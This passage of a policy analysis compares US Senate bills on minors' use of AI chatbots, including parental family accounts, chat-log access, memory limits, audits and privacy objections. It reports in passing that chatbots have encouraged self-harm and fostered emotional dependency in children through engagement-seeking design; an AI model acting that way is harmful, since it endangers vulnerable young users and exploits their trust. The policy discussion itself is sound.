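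The precedent is weaker for older teenagers. COPPA protects young children's data, whereas the CHATBOT Act would let a parent stop a 17-year-old from opening an account at all. Congress has another model for teenagers in COPPA 2.0, which the Senate passed in March and which Mollenkamp describes as extending data protections to everyone under 17. As introduced, that bill would rely on teenagers' own consent to data collection.

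Committee staff also told Axios that they wanted a law that judges would not strike down under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* notes that many state laws on children's online safety have failed on those grounds. The bill's design suggests that the staff thought rules on settings would be easier to defend than rules on content, though they did not say so. A rule that switches off badges applies whatever a teenager is discussing, while a rule against encouraging suicide requires someone to judge what the chatbot wrote. A company that feared penalties under a content rule might block questions about grief.

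The substitute gave up some of this advantage by adding rules on content, although the First Amendment does not protect obscene material. The consent requirement could also be challenged, because it could keep a teenager from using a chatbot for any purpose.

### What each sponsor stresses

Cruz talks most about parental control and the opportunities AI offers. In both April and August he said that AI could help children's education and that the bill would keep America in the lead. At the markup he also spoke as the father of two teenage girls. According to his prepared remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, almost all parents struggle over whether to let their children use new technology "because the horror stories are real". He wants parents to be able to allow this with less fear.

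Schatz puts more of the responsibility on companies. He worries about chatbots replacing friendships and wants to "hold AI companies accountable". His office's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms* says the bill would "require higher safety safeguards for young users", a phrase missing from the committee's announcement. In August he spoke of safeguards for children and teens, but of parents managing AI use by "young kids". In the committee's release that month, parents would be in charge of teenagers' use as well. This may be only a difference in wording, but a senator could easily support safe settings for a 17-year-old and still have doubts about letting her parents read everything she writes.

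Senator John Curtis says that parents deserve "both clarity and control", and he argues in a release from his office that parents, "not algorithms", should be in charge. To provide that clarity, the bill would require companies to explain each control in ordinary language.

In April Schiff argued for the bill by citing tragedies in California and elsewhere, and chatbots that had encouraged self-harm, emotional dependency and violence. He called the bill "a first step" towards protecting children's health and safety online. Eight weeks later he and Curtis introduced what he thought should come next, the SAFE KIDS Act. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), the act would require companies to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children, estimate users' ages and submit to independent safety audits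 every year. It would also ban chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or make them dependent.

So at least two of the four sponsors do not think parental controls are enough. They can still support family accounts because Congress might agree on them sooner.

### Why such different groups support it

The bill's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, one of the country's largest teachers' unions, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. They also include Encode AI, a student-founded group that campaigns for AI safety rules, and Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian organisation. These groups would struggle to agree on what a chatbot should tell a teenager about sex or politics, but they did not have to, because the April text left most such questions to each family.

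The conservative groups tend to present parental authority as good in itself. The Southern Baptist commission welcomes a bill that hands "the reins of power back to parents". The American Principles Project wants parents to direct their children's online experience. Concerned Women for America says chatbots expose minors to sexual content, encouragement of suicide and "false gender ideology". Many teachers in the union would object to that last phrase. But under the bill, parents who shared the concern could look for such conversations in the chat log, and other parents could ignore them.

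Concerned Women for America also says that more than 70 percent of "kids" use the technology. It gives no source, but the figure is close to Common Sense Media's figure for the share of teenagers who had ever tried a companion chatbot.

Other groups care more about how companies build chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, likes that the bill would limit risky design features and order research. Its president, Brad Carson, wants AI systems for children to be "designed with their safety in mind from the start". Encode AI calls the bill a "smart, bipartisan step forward" and says parents need real tools.

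Several organisations that fight child exploitation also see a design problem. The 3Strands Global Foundation, which teaches children to recognise manipulation, compares a chatbot built for "maximum engagement, unlimited memory, and emotional mimicry" with the people it warns children about. It argues that no child can deal with such a chatbot alone and that education cannot solve the problem without policy and industry help. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation stresses mandatory defaults and the power of the FTC and state attorneys general to enforce them. Its lawyer Tori Hirsch told Mollenkamp that the bill's exemptions were helpful, but that people will argue about what any list of exemptions leaves out.

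The committee's collection has no statement from the teachers' union or the America First Policy Institute, so their reasons for supporting the bill are unclear. In March, before the sponsors introduced the bill, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, explained a related alliance with Moms for Liberty, which campaigns against race and LGBTQ themes in schools. She said the two groups had agreed on almost nothing before, but "we're seeing what is happening to our kids", and she described the fight as one against money (Jones, 2026, *Conservative group, teacher's union team up on chatbots*). Her reasoning sounds closer to Schatz's wish for accountable companies than to the Southern Baptists' defence of parental authority.

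In the lists of supporters, the statement printed under the Abundance Institute's name is about the JAWBONE Act, a separate bill that deals with government pressure over online speech. The 18 groups that the committee named in August are the same 18 that Curtis's office named when the sponsors introduced the bill. The committee may have reused that list, so the apparent loss of five supporters since April probably means little, and the August list is weak evidence that these groups had studied the substitute.

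### What the chatbot companies have said

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI appear to have made no public statement on the CHATBOT Act. Committee staff told Axios in April that AI companies had seen the bill and that they expected to make changes to it. In May, Mollenkamp reported that neither Cruz's bill nor Hawley's had industry support.

Two trade associations have spoken against the bill, and Google and Meta belong to both. NetChoice, which also counts OpenAI as a member, said in April that the bill "runs into protected rights" under the First Amendment. Mollenkamp's *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill* quotes NetChoice vice-president Amy Bos comparing the bill to state laws with "ID gates" and demands for documents proving who a child's parent is. The comparison overstates the April text, which requires neither age verification nor government-issued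 identification. But a company would still need some way to check that the person giving consent was the teenager's parent.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued against the sponsors from their own principle that parents should decide. CCIA vice-president Brian McMillan said in *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) that "Parents, not politicians" should make these decisions. The association argued that parents already have many tools and that federal mandates would replace their judgement.

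The sponsors have a good answer to part of CCIA's argument. Parents can use only the tools a company decides to offer, and the company can change or withdraw them. The bill would guarantee certain controls at every service it covers. CCIA's argument is stronger against the locked settings in the April text, which override a parent's judgement.

Individual companies have supported other rules for minors. OpenAI endorsed KOSA, the Senate's online safety bill with a duty of care. Engadget's *OpenAI endorses the Kids Online Safety Act* quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as saying that stronger safeguards for teenagers came too late on social media. The Hispanic Business Council makes a similar argument in support of the CHATBOT Act. OpenAI also backed a California bill to protect children from companion chatbots, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of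 California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. It could have reasons to prefer those bills, so we can't infer much from either endorsement about its view of family accounts.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal rules that would require notices that chatbots are not sentient, ban game-like rewards and require a procedure for directing users to help when they ask about self-harm. The ban on rewards is stricter than the April text, which would let a parent switch them back on. But Google's short list of protections for minors does not mention parental consent.

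Google has also helped write state chatbot laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their main products. The CHATBOT Act's "primary function" test could exempt the chatbot in Google's search engine, though there is no public evidence that Google asked for it.

### What has to be true for the bill to work

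The bill relies on parents to use the controls. The HSA Coalition supports the bill but warns that even mandatory family accounts rest on "the vigilance of parents and family". It says parental controls on children's devices were a "fragile defense" against social media. The default settings would help if parents did little, but they can't replace a parent who reads a chat log and notices that a child is in trouble.

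Companies would also have to know which users are minors, because if a child passes for an adult, the parents would never hear about the account. Schiff and Curtis presumably saw this gap, since their later bill would require age estimation.

Finally, what parents read would have to help them act well. A father whose son has asked a chatbot about suicide might see the message, talk to him and call a doctor. He might also miss the message among hundreds of others, or punish the boy for it. In the debate on the House bill, Frank Pallone warned that "complete access and control" could harm teenagers in unsupportive or abusive homes. The CHATBOT Act as introduced has no exception for these teenagers, even if a child asks the chatbot how to get help against the parent who can read the log.

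## The privacy case against the bill

Privacy groups worry most about the chat log that supporters want parents to have. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, published the fullest critique, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), five days before the August markup. It argues that Congress should not prescribe how families supervise teenagers. The Reason Foundation reaches a similar conclusion from a libertarian position and warns of "surveillance infrastructure". Both critiques address the April text.

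Privacy groups disagree about the Senate's chatbot bills. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and more than a dozen partners backed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act before the markup, Broadband Breakfast reported. In its letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), EFF objects to both that bill and the CHATBOT Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's August list of the CHATBOT Act's supporters includes the American Counseling Association, whose members depend on clients confiding in them.

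### One model for every family

EFF points out that some parents supervise their children's chatbot use closely, others set general rules, and many are still working out what they think. But the bill would make every covered company build the same kind of family account. In EFF's view, this treats a high school senior much like an elementary school child.

That comparison goes too far, because parents could decline a family account for a 17-year-old but not for an 8-year-old. EFF also describes family accounts as "a default for teenagers", but section 4 only requires companies to offer one when they ask for consent.

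EFF has a stronger argument about the family account itself. Section 5 gives parents the same powers over a "child or teen", whatever the child's age. Parents who want to adjust a 17-year-old's locked settings must also accept access to the teen's chat log. A company might not even be allowed to keep the log closed until a parent asks for it, because every control in section 5 must start at its most protective setting, and a court could take that to mean that access to the log is on by default.

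EFF answers that parents who want such accounts can choose services that offer them. But often a teenager chooses the chatbot and the parents hear about it later. That is a good argument for guaranteed time limits and notification settings, but not for requiring parents to accept access to the transcripts in order to adjust those controls.

Cruz attacked the memory limit in Markey's bill as "one-size fits all", according to LaCasse. By the same reasoning, parents should be able to choose adjustable settings without a transcript.

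The Reason Foundation adds that the bill would "freeze product design at enactment". This is only partly true, because companies could design their own memory presets and tools for analysing the log, but they could not replace the log itself. If research showed that alerts about signs of danger protected teenagers better than transcripts did, a company could add the alerts but would still have to provide the transcripts. Reason does not object to family accounts, but it wants Congress to encourage companies to offer them instead of punishing companies that do not follow a set design.

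### The chat log as a target

EFF warns that family accounts would create a "permanent, centralized record" of teenagers' conversations, which would attract "hackers, identity thieves, civil litigants" and others. It also mentions family disputes and account break-ins.

"Permanent" is EFF's word, but the April text sets no date after which a company may delete the log. It also sets no security standard for the log, does not require companies to encrypt it and does not limit which employees may read it.

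Companies already store many of these conversations. According to the findings in the Senate text of Markey's bill, chatbots often retain what users write in order to personalise replies and train models. Hackers who broke into a large chatbot company today would probably find minors' conversations. Litigants can already obtain such records too. In 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

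The bill would still add to the risk. Many services let a teenager delete a conversation or start a temporary one that does not appear in the history. If a teenager with a family account did this, the parent's record would be incomplete, so the company would probably have to keep a copy, even if it now stores as little as possible. The parent's login would also give an intruder a second way in. Because the bill requires tools for analysing the log "at scale", someone with a stolen password might be able to search years of messages for a name or an illness in seconds.

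Other laws would provide some protection. The FTC's rule under COPPA requires companies to keep under-13s' data reasonably secure and forbids them to keep it indefinitely. For teenagers, the FTC can treat careless security as an unfair practice, but that general power sets no specific limit on how long a company may keep a 16-year-old's messages. Protection is therefore weakest for teenagers, the group that the bill newly brings under parental consent.

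The April text contains one limit on data, in section 7. If a company voluntarily collects personal data to comply with the bill, it may not use the data for anything else or keep it longer than compliance requires. This partly addresses the Reason Foundation's fear of a breach of the identity documents and face scans that companies might collect to check ages and family relationships. Theft of such data can harm a child for years. R Street's *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act*, a letter about an earlier chatbot bill, cites a finding that more than half of minors whose identities were stolen reported being denied credit because of it.

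Section 7 probably protects the chat log much less. A company collects a teenager's messages to run the chatbot, not to comply with the law. Even if the section applied, a company could argue that complying means keeping the full record for as long as the account exists. EFF's claim that the bill addresses "none of those risks" is therefore slightly exaggerated, but close to the truth for conversations.

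Congress could fix much of this and still keep family accounts. It could require companies to delete log entries after a fixed period and specify how they must secure the rest. The April text would already allow a company to encrypt the log so that only the parent could open it, although the tools for analysing it would then have to run on the parent's device. A short retention period could erase conversations that families may need as evidence if they sue a chatbot company.

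The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, prefers a comprehensive consumer privacy law that would also cover chatbots, and asked the committee for one, according to CADE Project's *CDT urges Senate to revise online child safety bills over constitutional concerns*. Such a law could protect the stored conversations of adults as well as minors.

Markey's bill might conflict with the CHATBOT Act's log. The substitute he took to the markup would let a company process what a minor writes for only three purposes: producing the chatbot's replies, testing for risks of harm, and dealing with the risks it finds. It defines processing to include analysing or "otherwise handling" data. Showing parents their child's conversations, or summarising them, does not clearly fit any of these purposes. If Congress passed both bills with this wording, the CHATBOT Act would require companies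 to provide a log that the Youth AI Privacy Act appears to forbid. The committee later amended Markey's text and may have removed the conflict. If it did not, the two bills would need an express exception for parents.

### A child's consent rule for teenagers

EFF objects to extending COPPA's parental consent requirement to teenagers. Federal law does not require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book, read Wikipedia or type a question into Google. EFF sees no reason to require permission to ask an AI assistant the same question, which teenagers may also use for research, writing and coding.

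Supporters can answer that a chatbot, unlike a library book, can flatter a lonely teenager and keep the conversation going all night. This is a good reason to treat chatbots differently from books, but a weaker reason to require the same consent from a girl who is debugging a program and a boy who thinks the chatbot is his girlfriend. The bill's educational exemption does not distinguish between them if both use a general assistant.

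Parental consent intrudes less on private questions than EFF's comparison suggests. A parent consents only once, and a girl whose mother has consented to an ordinary account can ask about contraception without her mother seeing the question.

Teenagers have a bigger problem if a parent refuses or cannot be found. Section 4 provides no appeal and no age below 18 at which teenagers can decide for themselves. The bill counts a legal guardian as a parent, but a boy who lives with his grandmother without a formal guardianship might have nobody who could consent for him. A school cannot consent either. A teacher who wanted a class to open accounts with a general chatbot would need permission from a parent of every pupil, and a pupil whose parent did not reply could be left out. Teenagers without consent could still use chatbots that work without an account.

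EFF also argues that the bill "inverts" COPPA, because a law meant to limit the collection of children's data would lead companies to collect more. Companies would need a way to contact a teenager's parent and some evidence of the relationship, and they might also check users' ages more strictly. But the April text would bar them from using a teenager's data for targeted advertising, which COPPA does not do for anyone over 12. The net effect on a teenager's privacy depends mostly on whether they have a family account. A teenager without one might gain some privacy from advertisers in return for a parent's details, while a teenager with one would also lose privacy at home.

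EFF would prefer that the FTC use its existing powers against misleading or unsafe AI products, and that Congress wait for the results of the agency's inquiry into how AI companies protect minors. This approach would avoid creating the new records, but it would also let companies decide which controls parents get.

### When the parent is the danger

The April text makes no exception for teenagers who have reason to fear a parent, and it applies the same rules whether a child asks about algebra or about an assault.

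A 15-year-old whose stepfather hits her might ask a chatbot whether this counts as abuse. If her mother has opened a family account, the question goes into a log that her mother can read and may show to the stepfather. The bill would not require anyone to warn the girl beforehand. A boy who asks whether he might be gay could lose his home if his parents read the question and object strongly enough.

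Pregnancy and sexual health raise a similar problem. Every state lets at least some minors consent to testing for sexually transmitted infections without a parent, because teenagers might otherwise avoid getting tested. A girl could get a confidential test at a clinic and still reveal it to her parents by asking a chatbot what the result meant.

Only one parent has to consent, which creates another risk when parents are separated. A father could open a family account for a daughter who lives with her mother and read what she writes about life there. If the parents were fighting over custody, he could use the messages in court. In a family with a history of violence, he might learn from the messages where she and her mother now live.

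Most parents are not dangerous, and a log can also expose abuse by someone else. A mother might read in the log that her son asked a chatbot what to do about a coach who has been sending him sexual messages. Parents can already take a child's phone and read what is on it, but a teenager can delete messages from a phone and probably could not delete them from a record that the law required to be complete.

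An exception requiring companies to hide conversations about abuse from parents would be hard to design. Their software would have to recognise those conversations and would sometimes fail, and a gap in the log could make a violent parent suspicious. It would be simpler to let parents adjust a teenager's settings without seeing transcripts, at least from age 16. Congress could also require a plain warning to minors that a parent may be reading. The girl with the violent stepfather could then take her question elsewhere, though the warning might stop other teenagers from asking for help at all.

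### The objections after the August substitute

One of the Reason Foundation's complaints was that the April bill prescribed product designs instead of setting standards for outcomes. The substitute's duties on obscene material and suicide partly address this. But the design rules appear to remain, so EFF's objection to a single model still applies. Neither Cruz nor Curtis has mentioned a retention period or a security standard for the log.

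The new duty to notify parents about suicidal children probably strengthens the privacy objection. To notify anyone, a company must first detect the danger, which in practice means scanning minors' conversations with software. Some companies already do this, and the duty would in effect require the others to do it too. It would also create a very sensitive record that a particular child had talked about suicide. Many parents would gladly accept this in exchange for an early warning.

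Cruz describes the duty as applying only to family accounts, but the Office of Senator Curtis does not mention that limit. If the duty has no such limit, a company might have to report a conversation to a parent who had chosen not to monitor the account. Supporters could then no longer say that declining a family account keeps everything private.

For a teenager in danger at home, a notice could be worse than the log. A violent father might never read hundreds of pages of chat, but he would probably read a message saying that his daughter had asked about suicide. The substitute may include the SAFE KIDS Act's exception for such children, but that exception covers only the notice, so the father could still open the log. The duty to direct her to a crisis service might help her more, because it could put her in touch with someone outside the family.

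## The case that companies, not parents, should carry the duty

Some senators, bereaved parents and child-safety groups argue that companies should make chatbots safe by default, before parents change any settings. Most of them have pushed for rival bills rather than opposing the CHATBOT Act. Two of the act's sponsors, Curtis and Schiff, partly agree with them.

### Why parents may be the wrong people

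Federal rules, not parents, set the gap between a crib's bars, because a baby can die if the gap is wrong and the manufacturer is in the best position to get it right. On this view, a chatbot that helps a 13-year-old plan a suicide is also a defective product, and giving parents a settings page does not fix the defect.

A company knows its chatbot better than parents do, though parents may know their own child best. The company can run thousands of simulated conversations before it releases a model and see which ones go wrong. A parent with access to the chat log sees only one child's conversations, and only after they have happened.

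The argument is strongest for children whose parents are absent or overworked. Suppose a 14-year-old's father works nights and approves the consent request without reading it. Under the April text, the boy gets some protection from locked settings, which limit his time and notifications but not what the chatbot tells him. If his father never answers, the boy may enter a false birth year and get an adult's account. A rule about the chatbot's behaviour would not depend on his father, but if it covered only known minors, it would still miss the boy if he had lied about his age.

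At the September 2025 hearing, Matthew Raine told senators that OpenAI should guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model his son had used. When Hawley announced the GUARD Act, he said Congress had a moral duty to set "bright-line rules". Blumenthal, his cosponsor, compared chatbot companies with social media companies that had asked for trust and not earned it. "I'm done with 'trust us'," he said in remarks his office published in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. He also warned that no family was immune.

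Blumenthal thanked the parents in the room that day, and bereaved parents also attended the markup where the Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act. Their presence shows that they want Congress to act, but it doesn't show which remedy they prefer.

Senator Markey blames the companies' incentives. When he introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March, he said that Big Tech spoke "only one language: profit" and used manipulative tricks to keep children hooked (Markey's office, 2026). Before the August markup, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), and 14 other groups wrote to the Commerce Committee in support of his bill. The other groups included Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and ParentsSOS, which represents families who have lost children to online harms.

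The letter cites a 2026 Common Sense Media survey of children aged 9 to 17, which found that 67 percent had used chatbots. Of those who used AI, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or roughly 8 percent of all children in the age range, said AI sometimes understood them better than most people did. Among daily users, 42 percent said they would find it hard to give up AI for a month.

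These figures suggest that a sizeable minority of children confide in AI and that many daily users feel attached to it. They do not show that parents who knew about this would fail to help. But a child who thinks a chatbot understands her better than her family does may be the least likely to tell her parents about it.

### The GUARD Act: no companions for minors

A bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would keep minors away from companion chatbots altogether. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026. A House version by Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, is essentially identical, according to PYMNTS.

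The committee's text, published as the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), defines a companion by how it behaves. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also do at least one of two things:

- show persistent affection or attachment towards the user, or engage with the user's emotional disclosures
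- keep up a persistent identity or character and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

A Character.AI persona that plays a teenager's boyfriend clearly counts as a companion. ChatGPT is a harder case. It usually presents itself as software, but its sympathetic replies to a teenager who confides in it every night might count as engaging with emotional disclosures. If they did, OpenAI would have to bar minors or give them a version that did not behave like a companion. The ban could therefore act as a design rule for general assistants. A cautious company might comply by having its chatbot give a grieving 15-year-old a helpline number and little else.

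On a narrower reading, the ban would not cover general assistants, so it would not have kept Raine's son from ChatGPT. The bill's criminal offences would still apply, because they cover every kind of chatbot. A company would commit an offence if it offered the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to kill themselves.

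Before approving the bill, the committee narrowed it to require accounts and age verification only for companion chatbots. The 2025 version would have required them for all chatbots. The committee also raised the maximum penalty from $100,000 to $250,000. Under the bill, a mother could not permit her shy 17-year-old to use a companion, even if she thought it was helping the teenager practise conversation.

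### The SAFE KIDS Act: safe design and outside audits

The U.S. Senate text of Curtis and Schiff's SAFE KIDS Act would let minors use chatbots but require a company to assess the risks to children before release, before any major update and once a year. The company would also have to reduce those risks before children could use the product, and publish a policy describing the risks and its safeguards.

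The bill would also restrict what a chatbot may write. A company could not knowingly or recklessly offer children a chatbot that encouraged eating disorders, suicide or serious harm to others. The same standard would apply to replies designed to isolate a child from family or friends, make the chatbot the child's main emotional support, or discourage breaks. A chatbot also could not encourage a child to keep things from a parent. These rules deal with the relationship between child and chatbot, which the CHATBOT Act's time limit affects only indirectly.

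Parents would still get controls over memory, hours of use, individual features and the use of their child's data for training. They would see which chatbots the child used and for how long, but the bill does not list access to the chat log among the required tools. Companies would have to regularly promote the controls to parents and test whether parents and children understand them.

One clause of the bill supports this view of responsibility by generally preventing a company from defending itself in a lawsuit on the grounds that a parent changed or switched off a setting. For example, if a mother turned off a time limit so that her son could finish an essay, and the chatbot later encouraged him to hurt himself, the company generally could not use her decision as a defence.

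An independent auditor would check the company's work every year, using test accounts instead of real children's conversations. The FTC would receive the full report and the public a summary. Outside inspection of the product would respond to Blumenthal's distrust without a ban.

The audit rules have a drafting problem, though. The company must pay for the audit, but the auditor must not have received money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years or receive any during the audit. Paying the auditor afterwards might satisfy the text, but it would disqualify them from the next three annual audits. Few firms that understand both AI and child development could work under that rule, so Congress would probably have to loosen it or have the FTC pay auditors from a common fund.

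A company that failed to provide a required safeguard would face a penalty of $1,000 per violation for each user. For a service with a million users under 18, one missing safeguard could mean a penalty of $1 billion. A large company could not easily choose to pay that instead of complying.

### The Kim-Husted bill

Andy Kim and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, announced a narrower bill on 30 July. Like the GUARD Act, it covers companion chatbots, but it regulates how they treat minors instead of banning minors from using them. It would bar the chatbots from encouraging self-harm, posing as licensed professionals or holding romantic conversations, and it would also require parental safeguards, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A 16-year-old could still rehearse a job interview with a companion chatbot, but it could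 not act as her boyfriend.

Like the GUARD Act, the bill depends on distinguishing companion chatbots from general assistants. How warmly a company's chatbot speaks could determine which set of rules the company must follow.

### The Youth AI Privacy Act: features that parents cannot switch on

Markey's bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, overlaps most with the CHATBOT Act. Both cover rewards, notifications and unprompted messages. The CHATBOT Act's April text would let a parent turn these features on, while the U.S. Senate text of Markey's substitute would ban them for known minors even if a parent wanted them. The substitute would also ban typing bubbles and other signals that make software seem like a person.

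There is little reason to let a parent approve a badge for chatting 30 days in a row. But a parent might reasonably want a chatbot to remind a forgetful 16-year-old about homework. Markey's text would block that reminder too, because it exempts only notifications telling users that the chatbot is AI.

The substitute would also bar companies from profiling minors by personality or behaviour and from training models on their data, except to find and reduce risks of harm. The groups behind the August letter argue that the bill's advertising ban would weaken the incentive to build addictive chatbots. That is plausible for a service that relies on advertising, but a service that sells subscriptions still gains when a teenager is too attached to cancel.

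The bill Markey took to the markup let parents sue companies for damages, including punitive damages. The committee removed that right, as EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reported, so families would depend on the FTC or a state attorney general to enforce the bill. EPIC still welcomed the committee's vote. It said the bill reflected many principles of its own model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which calls for privacy, safety, transparency and accountability protections for chatbots.

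The table compares the GUARD Act as reported in May, the SAFE KIDS Act as introduced, and Markey's substitute before the committee amended it.

| Bill | Who is covered | Main bans | What parents can change | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Minors using companions; some rules for all chatbots | All companion use by minors; sexual conduct with minors; inducing suicide or violence | Nothing | Up to $250,000 per violation or offence |
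| SAFE KIDS Act | Every user not shown to be an adult | Sexual content; encouraging self-harm or dependence; advertising | Memory, time, features and use of data for training | $1,000 per violation per user; $10,000 for some wilful violations; other FTC penalties |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Users the company knows, or should know, are minors | Advertising, profiling, notifications, rewards and most training on minors' data | Length of memory, up to 30 days | FTC penalties; state lawsuits; parents' lawsuits, later removed |

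None of the three would require a parent's consent before a teenager opened an account. That helps the boy whose father never answers, but his father might never learn that he uses a chatbot.

### The dispute over chatbot memory

Senators' most open disagreement over how far a parent's authority should reach came on 5 August, when they debated chatbot memory. Markey's bill originally required the FTC to decide how long a chatbot could use what a minor had told it. Markey agreed to drop that requirement, and his substitute wrote the limits into the legislation.

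Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday evening that her friends have dropped her. Under the default, the chatbot can use this if she returns within 12 hours. Even if she writes several times a day, the session ends on Thursday evening, three days after it began, and the chatbot has to start afresh. The company cannot extend the session by having the chatbot message her first.

Her mother could choose a session of up to 30 days. She would have to consent separately, after a warning that a longer memory might increase privacy risks and weaken the chatbot's safeguards. The company could not preselect the longer period or make it a condition of using the chatbot.

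Cruz accepted part of this. "A default period for memory retention makes sense," he said, according to LaCasse, but he wanted parents to be able to choose a different period or opt out of automatic deletion. His example was language learning. A girl studying Spanish for a year would have to tell the chatbot every month which tenses she had mastered and which words she kept forgetting. Her mother might know that she used the chatbot only for Spanish.

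Markey would accept no more than 30 days of memory. Broadband Breakfast quoted him calling the cap "a reasonable guardrail against effectively having a permanent memory for minors". Cantwell also argued that unlimited memory put children at risk. EPIC and its partners had made the same case in their August letter, objecting to chatbots that strengthen a child's attachment by bringing up worries and secrets the child has shared.

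Both sides wanted a short default and some parental choice, but they disagreed about whether a parent should be able to agree to more than 30 days. Cruz has a point about Spanish, because remembering a child's vocabulary list and progress poses little danger. But the setting does not separate schoolwork from what a child confides. A mother who lets the chatbot remember her daughter's Spanish lessons for a year also lets it remember for a year that her daughter feels ugly, and she may not know that her daughter told it this.

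A better rule might limit how long a chatbot remembers personal conversations but exempt schoolwork. Software would sometimes confuse the two, since a Spanish exercise can ask a student to describe her family. A company could instead keep a separate learning record that parent and child could both read and correct. After 30 days, the chatbot could use only that record. Markey's text would not allow this, because facts the company infers about a minor also count as personal data.

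Cruz almost certainly won, though press reports conflict. The Senate Commerce Committee lists his amendment, "as modified", among those it adopted. K-12 Dive reported that the committee added an amendment letting parents opt out of the 30-day cap, which matches LaCasse's account. Broadband Breakfast reported otherwise, but it also described 30 days as the default, while in Markey's text it is the maximum a parent can choose. The reporter may have been describing a version of the substitute without Cruz's change.

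The bill that left the committee most likely keeps a short default period but lets parents extend it beyond 30 days. The committee's record does not include the amendment's wording, so the modification may have added conditions for the longer period.

Markey lost the point, but the committee still passed his bill unanimously. His office called the vote "a huge step forward" for children's privacy and safety in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). If both bills became law in this form, they would treat memory in mostly the same way, and parents would make the final decision. That could easily change in the new Congress if Cantwell, who defended the cap, takes over the committee.

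### What the other side answers

Bans take away useful tools along with dangerous ones. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for targeted safeguards against documented harms and for helping parents, without "cutting children off from beneficial tools". The paper, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, treats blanket bans as a mistake carried over from social media.

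This is a fair objection to the GUARD Act if the bill's definition covers general assistants. It is weaker against a ban on chatbots that pose as a child's lover, because it is hard to name a benefit they offer that a teenager could not get elsewhere. The SAFE KIDS Act and Markey's bill would leave the tools available.

Heavy penalties could still lead companies to ban teenagers, even if Congress did not require it. A company that might owe $1,000 for every young user could decide that serving teenagers is not worth the risk. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while families were suing it. If companies did this, parents could not choose to let their teenagers use those chatbots, and teenagers who wanted one could turn to smaller services that ignored the law.

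Rules that apply only to minors also give companies a reason to find out which users are minors. Daly (2026) makes this objection to Markey's bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox*. The foundation would rather give users of every age the same privacy protections, according to Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox*. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, supports Markey's bill partly because it does not require age verification.

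Liu reported a related complaint about the whole August package from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partners, who wanted enforceable federal rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages. Such rules would also protect the boy with the false birth year. But they would restrict adults, who have a stronger claim to choose a chatbot with a long memory, and that would probably make the rules harder to pass.

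Supporters of the CHATBOT Act can also argue that it no longer leaves everything to parents. The August substitute includes some of the SAFE KIDS Act's duties on suicide, obscene material and crisis referrals, which would apply even if no parent opened the settings. Many senators evidently see the approaches as compatible, since the Commerce Committee approved Markey's bill and Cruz's on the same day, and Cruz had voted for the GUARD Act in April.

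But the substitute seems to have borrowed only part of the SAFE KIDS Act. When Cruz described it at the markup, he did not mention risk assessments, outside audits, a rule against making a child emotionally dependent, or any protection for parents who change a setting. Without that protection, a company sued over a child's death could argue that the mother had turned off the time limit herself. She would have to answer that argument, though a court might well reject it.

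## The case for lighter rules and AI education, including the LIFT AI Act

Some opponents of detailed rules acknowledge that chatbots have harmed children. In her August paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose writes that recent suicides, shootings and cases of radicalisation show a "clear need" for effective regulation. But she objects to age checks and vague definitions of harm, as well as to bans copied from social media law. She would rather give parents better tools, make companies disclose more and teach children about AI.

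### Which harms ITIF accepts and which rules it rejects

Ambrose accepts that children have found sexual, violent and suicidal material on chatbots, and that some killed or badly injured themselves partly because of unhealthy relationships with the technology. She also worries about rewards that exploit children, such as a companion that becomes "sad" when a user misses a day. But she rejects the word "addiction" because, she argues, alcohol and tobacco harm any child who uses them, while chatbots vary and research has not shown health damage on a similar scale.

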